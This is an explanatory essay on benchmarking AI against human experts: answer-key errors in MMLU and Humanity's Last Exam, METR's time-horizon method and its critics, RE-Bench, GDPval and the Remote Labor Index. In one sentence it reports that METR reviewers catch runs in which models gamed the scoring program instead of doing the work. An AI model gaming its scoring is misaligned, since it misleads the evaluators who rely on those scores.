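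It is also hard to match a given score to a kind of mathematician. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that another OpenAI model, o3-mini, solved 28% of the problems at the hardest of the three levels, only slightly below its average across all three. A student who did equally well on undergraduate and research problems would be very unusual. According to the essay, some problems at every level need few ideas, and models solve those. If so, a model and a team with the same score may have solved their problems in quite different ways.

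### Humanity's Last Exam, which has no human baseline

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI created *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. Nearly 1,000 people wrote the questions, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. According to Scale Labs, the best 50 questions won $5,000 each and the next 500 won $500 each. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short exact answer.

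The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam tested each proposed question on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. The low scores at launch were therefore partly due to this selection, as with SuperGLUE. Neuroscience News' article *Humanity's Last Exam* reports scores of 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 8% for o1.

No group of people has sat the exam under conditions that would give an ordinary human baseline, and it is not obvious which group should. The people who wrote the questions would together score close to 100%, apart from mistakes, because each could answer their own. Any one of them would probably score a few per cent, since expertise in one field is little help with the other hundred. A model scoring 10% and a model scoring 50% would therefore both score above every individual and below the group, so these comparisons would not distinguish between them. A more useful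 baseline would follow GPQA and give each question to several specialists in its field who had not written it. With 2,500 questions in such narrow areas, that would be slow and very expensive.

### What happens when models pass the experts?

By late 2026 models had overtaken every human figure that these benchmarks had.

| Benchmark | Human figure (%) | Leading model at launch (%) | Latest score found (%) |
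|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.5 (online workers), 89.8 (estimated experts) | 43.9 | above 90 |
| GPQA Diamond | about 70 (experts in the field) | 39 | 96.0 |
| FrontierMath | 19 (average team), 35 (any team) | below 2 | 97.6 (hardest problems only) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | none | 8 | 74.2 (with tools) |

The MMLU score comes from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the journal version of the Humanity's Last Exam paper by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors. The next two scores are GPT-6 Astra's, as reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The FrontierMath score is for Tier 4, a set of still harder problems that Epoch AI added after the contest, so it is not directly comparable with the teams' 19%, but it leaves little doubt that the model would beat the teams if the contest were held again. The last row comes from Anthropic's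 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Once a model is this far ahead, the human score adds almost no information. The GPQA experts' score of about 70% doesn't help measure how much better a model with 96% is than one with 85%. The benchmark also hardly separates recent models from one another. In OpenAI's table, six models score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a difference of about seven of its 198 questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index in September because models had saturated it.

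### Wrong answer keys

When a model scores near the top, its remaining errors may be mistakes in the official answers. If 6% of those answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 94%, and a model that scores 97% must have matched some of the wrong answers. It might do so by luck, or because the questions and their official answers were in its training data.

Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand for their 2024 paper *Are We Done with MMLU?* and estimated that 6.49% of the benchmark's questions contain an error. Some of these are badly worded questions whose official answer a test-taker can still guess, so the highest honest score is not exactly 93.5%, but it is probably not much higher. Models with scores just above 90% had therefore almost finished the test. The errors also cluster. Gema and colleagues found faults in 57% of the virology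 questions they examined, so a model's MMLU score in that subject says little about its knowledge of viruses. (Safety evaluators use a separate, purpose-built virology test.)

The error rate in Humanity's Last Exam appears to be higher. In 2025 outside reviewers concluded that close to 30% of its chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. In response, Phan and colleagues reviewed questions in biology, chemistry and health and found that experts disagreed with the official answer about 18% of the time. Much of the difference comes from the rule for counting. Phan and colleagues note that their rate rises to about 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question. They also argue, correctly, that experts often disagree about complex health questions, but a question on which experts reasonably disagree should not be in an exam with one right answer.

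The exam's method of selecting questions would produce such errors even if the people who wrote them were careful. In a made-up example, people submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them have a wrong official answer. Models answer 70% of the other 950 correctly, so the organisers discard those 665 and keep 285. Models almost never match a wrong official answer, so nearly all of the 50 faulty questions stay in. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 15%, and human reviewers have to find them among questions so specialised that few people can check them. Any test that keeps only the questions models get wrong has this problem, and it gets worse as models improve.

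If 18% of the official answers were wrong across the whole exam, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 82%. Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2% would then be about 8 points below the maximum instead of 26. The true error rate is uncertain because the review covered only the subjects where critics had found problems. Mathematics answers are easier to check and may well be more reliable.

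The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions that should have fewer errors in its answer key. Half the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on it without tools in October. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and GPT-6 Astra 64%. Both got 78% on the reasoning questions, but on the knowledge questions Claude got 58% and GPT-6 Astra 50%. The low knowledge scores are a little surprising, since a model's knowledge is much broader than any person's. They probably reflect how obscure the facts are, but the set still has no human baseline, so we can't tell whether 58% is poor compared with specialists' scores.

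### Harder questions and unsolved problems

Another response to saturation is to discard the questions that models can already answer. Artificial Analysis did this with CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics questions. It removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five of their attempts, and GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40. This method selects questions by how hard they are for the models of 2026, so some of the discarded questions may be harder for a physicist than some of those that stayed.

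The last step is to set problems that nobody has solved, so that the model cannot have seen the answer and success is clearly significant. Epoch AI keeps a collection of open mathematical problems for this purpose. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of them, a question about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. AI Paper Delta's *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem* reports that Will Brian, the mathematician who contributed the problem, confirmed the solution. Three other models later solved it, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

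Unsolved problems cannot have a human baseline, because by definition nobody has solved them. A problem may be unsolved only because few mathematicians have tried it, and one of them might have solved it with another month's work. A model's solution is therefore stronger evidence of its ability when many capable people are known to have tried and failed.

When a problem has a numerical answer that can be improved, the best published result can serve as a baseline. For more than a decade, for example, the best result on gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra then helped to lower it to 186. The earlier records came from specialists working on a famous question, so this is a far more demanding comparison than an exam score. But it covers only one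 problem, which OpenAI chose to publicise after the result was known. Calculating a success rate would also require counting the problems on which the model failed.

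## How does human working time serve as a measure of difficulty?

A difficulty scale based on human working time leaves more room to track models' improvement than an exam does, because some tasks take a person five minutes and others take years. Researchers can add longer tasks as models get better.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its main figure is the 50% horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR's chart of horizons against model release dates became famous. The *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, as two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Each point on the chart is a statistical estimate that depends on choices about tasks,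 people and curve fitting.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The largest source is HCAST, a benchmark of 189 tasks that Rein and colleagues published in 2025. Skilled people made 563 timed attempts at those tasks, totalling more than 1,500 hours. METR added some very short tasks because early models such as GPT-2 failed at almost everything longer. It also added a few day-long research tasks from another benchmark, RE-Bench.

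METR pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Typically about four people attempt each task. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three programmers repair the online shop's payment fault in 20, 40 and 80 minutes, the task counts as 40 minutes long, because 40 is the cube root of 20 × 40 × 80. The ordinary average would be 47 minutes, because the slowest time affects it more.

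When nobody completes a task, or too few people do, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked. Nguyen and Fithian count such substitutes for 29% of the 228 tasks in the version of the task set that METR used for most of 2026.

METR then chooses a scaffold and fixes accidental problems on a small set of practice tasks, before running the model six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct those scores. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

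The last step is to fit a curve that relates success to human time. METR uses a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near 0%:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the human time in minutes and p is the chance that the model succeeds on a task of that length. The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, and its natural logarithm, ln, is the log-odds. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of 1.39, and a 50% chance means even odds and log-odds of 0. The constant α is the model's log-odds on a one-minute task, since log₂ 1 is 0. The slope β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. METR estimates α and β separately for each model, from all of that model's successes and failures.

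At the 50% horizon, the left side of the formula is 0, so log₂ t = α/β and t = 2^(α/β). At the 80% horizon, the left side is 1.39, so t is shorter.

### A worked example with GPT-5

METR first estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, relays an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These two numbers are enough to recover the curve relating the model's success rate to task length.

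Going from 25 to 137 minutes multiplies the task length by 5.48, which is 2.45 doublings. The log-odds of success fall from 1.39 to 0 over that range, so the slope β is 1.39/2.45, or about 0.57 per doubling. An 8-hour task (480 minutes) is 1.81 doublings beyond the 50% horizon, so GPT-5's log-odds there are about −0.57 × 1.81, or −1.03. This gives odds of 0.36 to 1, or a 26% chance of success.

GPT-5's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. It fails one in five tasks that take a person only 25 minutes, and it has a fair chance on tasks more than three times as long as its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Someone who knows only the horizon might expect near-certain success on shorter tasks and failure on longer ones.

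The prediction also depends on the choice of curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a well-known collection of mathematical programming puzzles and compared it with exponential decay. Exponential decay is what results if every additional minute of human work carries the same risk that the model goes wrong for good. On the puzzles, both curves ranked the models in much the same way and gave horizons of similar size. But two curves with the same 50% point can still differ widely further out, as GPT-5's figures show:

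| Human time for the task | Chance of success, METR's curve | Chance of success, exponential decay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 74% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |
| 40 hours | 9% | almost 0% |

The 50% horizon is the safest number to quote. The 80% horizon is less reliable, because METR's formula has only two adjustable quantities and cannot fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. One of the 2025 paper's main authors points out in a list of the measure's limitations (METR, 2026) that a model can end up with a lower 80% horizon after improving on tasks it used to do 20% of the time, because the better results on long tasks flatten the curve.

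A 50% success rate can combine tasks that the model always completes with tasks that it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if each run were independent and had the success probability given by the curve. Retrying therefore helps less than it would if runs were independent. Six independent attempts with a 50% chance each would give at least one success 98% of the time, but if the model always fails on a third of the tasks, six attempts can't succeed on more than two-thirds.

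### What a horizon does not mean

In METR's measure, a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not, as people often assume, to how long a model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. By long tasks, METR means work such as debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A long run of easy work does not count as a long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, since a thousand people could do them at once.

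The people METR times know nothing about the project beforehand, so METR compares them to new employees or freelance contractors. An engineer who maintains a shop's payment program might take ten minutes to fix a fault that would take a newcomer forty. A model with a 40-minute horizon would fix such a fault half the time, and each success would save that engineer only about ten minutes.

A 50% success rate is too low for some work. METR's co-author suggests that when mistakes are serious and hard to spot, a task is worth handing to a model only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. With GPT-5's slope, METR's formula gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds, but that figure is unreliable. The co-author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty. If scoring mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible,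 every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

### Results from March 2025 to November 2026

The 2025 paper covered 170 tasks and models going back to GPT-2 (2019). In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, METR reported that the models of the day almost always completed tasks that took people less than four minutes, but completed less than 10% of those that took people more than about four hours. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

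By the end of 2025 the set was running short of tasks that the newest models could not do. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged it to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31, and the rest were estimates. This is understandable, since three successful attempts at a 20-hour task take at least 60 hours of professional time, not counting failures. But it makes the human times least reliable for the tasks that matter most for new models.

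The revision changed the horizons of models that had not themselves changed:

| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks (95% interval) | 50% horizon, version 1.1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min (4 to 16 min) | 3.6 min (1.6 to 7.5 min) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28 min to 1 h 34 min) | 1 h (32 min to 1 h 46 min) |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) |
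| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h) |

METR calculates the intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing tasks and runs at random from its own data many times and measuring how much the horizon varies. Most of the changes in the table come from the different tasks and from chance variation between runs. The scaffold made a smaller difference overall, though OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with METR's old scaffold than with the new one.

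Horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so growth looked faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Over the whole period since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, although METR had not retested the oldest models on the new tasks. Horizons that double every 196 days grow about 3.6-fold in a year, while those that double every 131 days grow about 7-fold.

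Claude Opus 4.6 then came close to exhausting the new set within weeks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 50% horizon is the task length at which a model goes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing. The interval is wide because, when a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks available, the estimate depends on only a handful of failures, and removing a few of them changes it a lot. Small decisions about analysis also begin to matter. METR (2026) explained in March that it had made a mistake with regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme curves. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but had less effect on older ones.

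On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. A score above 16 hours therefore showed little more than that the model could do most of METR's tasks.

The replacement came in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It includes more open-ended tasks and tasks with far longer estimated human times, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. On the time-horizon tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, which multiplies horizons by ten in a year. That is about twice as fast as the seven-month doubling time in the original paper and a little faster than the version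 1.1 trend since 2023.

### Equal time budgets in RE-Bench

A time horizon does not account for how long the model takes, and it counts each attempt as a pass or a fail. RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues at METR published in 2024, instead gives people and models the same number of hours and compares the quality of their results.

RE-Bench has seven problems in machine learning research, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip or repairing a damaged language model. The problems are open-ended, so there is always a better answer to look for. The score is 0 for the starting solution and 1 for a strong solution that an expert prepared beforehand. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

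With two hours per problem, the best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. For the 32-hour comparison, the researchers took the best result from several eight-hour attempts by people and from a larger number of shorter runs by agents.

The experts needed much of the first two hours just to understand the problem, while the agents began producing and testing solutions within minutes but gained less from additional time. So the same agents on the same problems were far better or clearly worse than experts, depending on the time limit. Whether equal time is fair is also debatable, because an hour of an agent's work cost much less than an hour of an expert's. Equal budgets would have favoured the agents more. The models of late 2026 are far stronger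 than those agents, so the ratios are out of date, but any comparison with a single time limit may hide a similar reversal.

### How accurate are the human times?

METR treats the human time for each task as known, although it usually comes from a few people and sometimes from a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong author ErnestScribbler (2026), includes this uncertainty in its estimates of the time horizons and their trend.

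Failed attempts have the clearest effect. Suppose a fourth programmer works on the payment fault for two hours and gives up. METR would drop this attempt and keep its estimate of 40 minutes, but the failure suggests that some professionals need longer. Even if the fourth programmer had been about to succeed, the geometric mean of 20, 40, 80 and 120 minutes would be 53 minutes, about a third more. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account across METR's tasks, model horizons rose by 28–47%. An increase of that size would raise GPT-5's revised horizon from 3 hours 34 minutes to between about four and a half and five and a quarter hours.

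METR's co-author defends its choice on the grounds that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty, and the hours they spent on those attempts don't show how long the work takes. Using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would lengthen the human times by about 25%, while hiring top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would shorten them. METR also expects its times to be too long for people who already know the project. These errors partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much. ErnestScribbler calculates that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3.

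Errors in the human times affect the trend much less than the individual horizons. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor. A model with a true horizon of two hours appears to have one hour, and a later model with eight hours appears to have four, but the true and measured horizons both double twice. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, and the confidence intervals of the horizons became only 14% wider. Even an error of a factor of 2.3 corresponds to only about five months of progress at the version 1.1 rate.

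An error that grows with task length would distort the measured doubling time. This could happen if only the strongest professionals finish the hardest tasks, because the recorded times for long tasks would then come from unusually fast people. If METR recorded one-hour tasks correctly but ten-hour tasks as five hours, it would measure a rise in the true horizon from one hour to ten as 2.3 doublings instead of 3.3. If that rise took 20 months, the measured doubling time would be almost nine months instead of six. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the data to do so. METR's co-author passes on a similar worry from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who noted that most of the longer tasks have no measured times. If the estimates for those tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

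Nathan Witkin was harsher in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. He objected to engineers and businesspeople sharing the chart as a sign that models may soon replace a large share of the world's knowledge workers. METR's supporters replied that other benchmarks show similar trends. In a comment at Transformer, Witkin answered that this agreement proves little, because many of those benchmarks' human times are also guesses, their tasks are also unrealistic, and AI companies train their models heavily on the same kinds of task.

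Guesses about human times are a less serious problem than the way models are trained, because random errors in those times hardly change the doubling time. Only an error that grows with task length would. Companies can train a model on any task with an automatic score, so models may improve faster on such tasks than on other work. Every benchmark with automatic scoring would then show the same inflated trend. METR's co-author largely concedes this, writing that to avoid overestimating real performance, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is hard. The horizon data cannot show how large this effect is, because all the tasks have automatic scores.

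### Do longer tasks always get harder for models?

In METR's formula, each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by fitting a formula in which difficulty can rise quickly over one range of times and slowly over another. They used item response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimate the difficulty of test items and the ability of test-takers together. To check the result, they hid about a fifth of the groups of related tasks, fitted the formula to the others, predicted the hidden results, and repeated this until every group had been hidden once. Their version did better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy they tried, though some margins were small.

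They found that difficulty for models rises fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. They do not explain why difficulty barely rises in that range. People may spend much of a 20-minute task reading and typing, which models do very quickly, so the extra minutes may add little difficulty for models.

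In version 1.1, the original GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes. Almost half of that growth, 3.1 of 6.5 doublings, falls between 3.5 and 30 minutes, a range where human time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model. GPT-4's revised horizon, which helped to make the recent trend look steeper, is in the same range.

Nguyen and Fithian do not reject the exponential trend. When they plotted their estimates of each model's ability without converting them into minutes, and stretched the scale to match METR's chart, the points fell almost exactly on METR's. They believe the points match because METR's estimate for each model uses that model's results on tasks of every length, which smooths out the flat stretch. METR's chart may therefore be more accurate as a measure of general ability on these tasks than as a measure in minutes. Nguyen and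 Fithian's analysis assumes that the tasks represent real work and that the human times have a consistent meaning, both of which Witkin disputes.

*BRIDGE* (2026) used the relationship in reverse. It learned from METR's data how difficulty for models corresponds to human time, then estimated human times for tasks in other benchmarks from the models' results alone. This is far cheaper than paying people to do the tasks. But the conversion would be very imprecise in the flat stretch, where tasks of 3 and 25 minutes are about equally hard for models. It also can't identify tasks that are quick for people but difficult for models, because it would label them as long.

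### Horizons in other kinds of work

Tasks that are quick for people and hard for models are common outside software. When METR applied the same method to other fields, horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes for this kind of computer use. METR's co-author attributes this partly to poor perception. He also estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR found similar exponential growth in several fields, so the shorter horizons may catch up, but a single horizon cannot describe a model's general ability.

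In other fields, human working time barely predicts where models fail. METR found only a weak relationship between human time and model success on questions about videos. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 paper by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically useful tasks. OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs and found no link between a job's price and a model's success rate, although higher-priced jobs should usually take more hours. This is surprising because METR's method works best in software. METR's co-author says he still doesn't know the reason.

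If success hardly depends on task length, the fitted curve is almost flat, and a small improvement in the model can move the horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, from minutes to days. Researchers who want a horizon for law or medicine would therefore first have to show that longer tasks in that field are harder for models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* rightly describes its horizons as summaries of one benchmark, which depend on the human times and the mix of problems.

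### Extending the trend

Many people use the chart to predict when models will do work that takes a person weeks or months. The trend in the original paper implied that models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in about 2030. METR's co-author considers this date and the doubling time among the paper's most important results, and more important than any particular model's horizon.

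Later models have arrived ahead of that schedule. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon must double 3.8 times to reach one working month. That would happen around spring 2028 if it doubles every seven months, and around spring 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months, as in the November update. In January 2026, Cotra expected the best horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, a little above the long-run trend. By early March, Opus 4.6 was already at about half that figure, and she judged her forecasts for software much too conservative.

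The data do not determine how the trend will continue. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible growth curves to the version 1.1 results. The curves fit past models about equally well but gave very different forecasts for future ones. Growth might speed up, for example, because a model that could do everything people can do would have no finite horizon. According to METR's co-author, changing one assumption about how quickly doublings get easier can move the predicted arrival of fully automated programming from 2028 to 2050 in the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI progress.

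The meaning of a month-long horizon is also somewhat unclear. Someone working on a month-long project asks colleagues questions, gets comments from a manager and changes the plan when a customer objects. The tasks used to measure horizons up to early 2026 involved no such exchanges. METR's co-author asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets normal feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone, and says there is no right answer based on those tasks.

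## How is a model's finished work compared with a professional's?

METR's time horizons depend on programs that score the work automatically. Programs can't reliably score how convincing a sales presentation is or how professional an animation looks, so researchers have people judge this kind of work. A grader from the profession compares a professional's deliverable (the finished product, such as a report, spreadsheet or video) with a model's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

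### How ties change the score

Studies usually give their main result as a win-or-tie rate, which is the share of comparisons in which graders rate the model's finished work as better than the professional's or equally good.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 30 | 45 |
| Ties | 40 | 10 |
| Losses | 30 | 45 |
| Win rate | 30% | 45% |
| Win-or-tie rate | 70% | 55% |
| Score if a tie counts as half a win | 50% | 50% |

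Models A and B are both level with the professionals, since each wins as often as it loses. But A's win-or-tie rate is 15 points higher than B's and its win rate is 15 points lower, only because graders called more ties for A. How often graders call ties may depend on their instructions as much as on the work. A win-or-tie rate above 50% therefore doesn't show that a model is better than professionals. A second professional exactly as good as the first would also score above 50% if graders called any ties.

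Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons with professionals' work and tied 14%, while the standard GPT-5.2 won 50% and tied 21%. The Pro version led by 10 points on wins but by only 3 on wins and ties combined. Brand and Burnham prefer the combined rate because some professional work leaves little room for improvement. That is reasonable, but readers also need to know how many comparisons were ties.

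### How OpenAI built GDPval

Both of those scores come from *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built it around the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they chose the occupations, usually five, with the highest total wages among those where at least 60% of tasks were digital, weighted by measures such as importance and frequency. GPT-4o classified the tasks, which came from a government list, as digital or not. The resulting 44 occupations include film editors, estate agents and social workers.

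Professionals then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total, based on their own work. They had at least four years of experience and 14 on average. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable made by a professional. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quotation that meets World Health Organization standards. Other people reviewed each task about five times. A task takes a professional 7 hours on average.

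Human graders compared the models' work with professionals' work on a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. Each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average. The grading was not perfectly blind, because the models' outputs had recognisable features. Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

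Two graders of the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time. This figure counts a pair of verdicts as full agreement if they match, half if only one grader called a tie, and zero if the graders chose opposite sides. Two people choosing sides by coin toss would score 50% on average, so the graders agreed more than chance, but not by much. Random disagreements largely cancel out over 1,980 comparisons, but a preference that most graders share, such as a liking for attractive slides, still affects the overall result.

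OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, which agreed with human graders 66% of the time. Human graders agreed with each other only 5 percentage points more often, but the automated grader's agreement with them was lower when it assessed OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models favour their own output, and they still recommend using human experts as graders.

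### GDPval results

In the first results, from September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate, at 47.6%. GPT-5 scored 38.8%, according to CoinGeek. Models did best on tasks that take people less than two hours, and their scores fell steadily as tasks got longer.

By February 2026 the top GDPval score was 74%, by GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5's score was a record when OpenAI announced it in April (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, but a gap of 2 or 3 points on 220 tasks may well be due to chance. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, the much stronger model it released later in the year (EconoTimes, 2026).

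Patwardhan and colleagues argued that GDPval has no upper limit, because OpenAI could replace the professional's deliverable with a stronger model's and continue the comparison. The benchmark could still rank models after that change, but the new scores would no longer measure models against people.

The paper also estimates how much time a professional would save by trying a model first. The professional checks the model's work and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough, so the expected time is

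M + R + (1 − w)H

The expected time to complete a task with a model's help is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the model's working time, R is the time needed to check the result, w is the model's win rate and H is the time the professional would take alone. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109 minutes, H was 404 minutes and w was 39%. The total is about 360 minutes, so the professional would be only 1.12 times as fast with GPT-5 as alone, even though GPT-5 itself finished the task 90 times faster. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have slowed the professional down. If w rose to GPT-5.5's 84.9% and nothing else changed, the professional would be about 2.3 times as fast as alone. As Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, the formula leaves out the consequences of serious mistakes that the professional misses.

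### The Remote Labor Index

Models score much lower on the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 240 freelance projects. Most came from people who work through Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The researchers bought work the freelancers had already done, for an average of $41 a project. Each project includes a brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the work the freelancer delivered. One is an animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and another is a new design for an engagement ring. The projects originally took people an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost a median of $200.

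For each project, three evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is acceptable and at least as good as the freelancer's. Evaluators know which work came from the AI, and their training covers common AI faults, such as unreadable text in images.

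In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects, and GPT-5 had 1.7%. The latest results, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, are 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave the top score as 16.1% in July, about one project more than the 15.8% above.

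### Why are the two sets of scores so far apart?

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons but on only 6.3% of the freelance projects. Project length cannot explain most of this gap. The freelance projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks on average, but when the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by human working time, models did no worse on long projects than on short ones, though there were too few successes to rule out a modest decline. The Center concluded that it could not calculate time horizons from these projects.

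The difference in file types probably matters more. GDPval tasks mostly require documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the freelance projects more often require video, 3D models, architectural drawings and audio. Mazeika and colleagues widened this difference by leaving out content writing, because AI systems could already do many such projects. The automation rate therefore covers a harder-than-average part of freelance work. In the first round, 17.6% of the AI deliverables had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete. One agent made an 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one.

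Some of those early failures happened because agents had only one hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. They now get up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticises the work before submission. However, Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even after the researchers had extended the time limit and installed more software.

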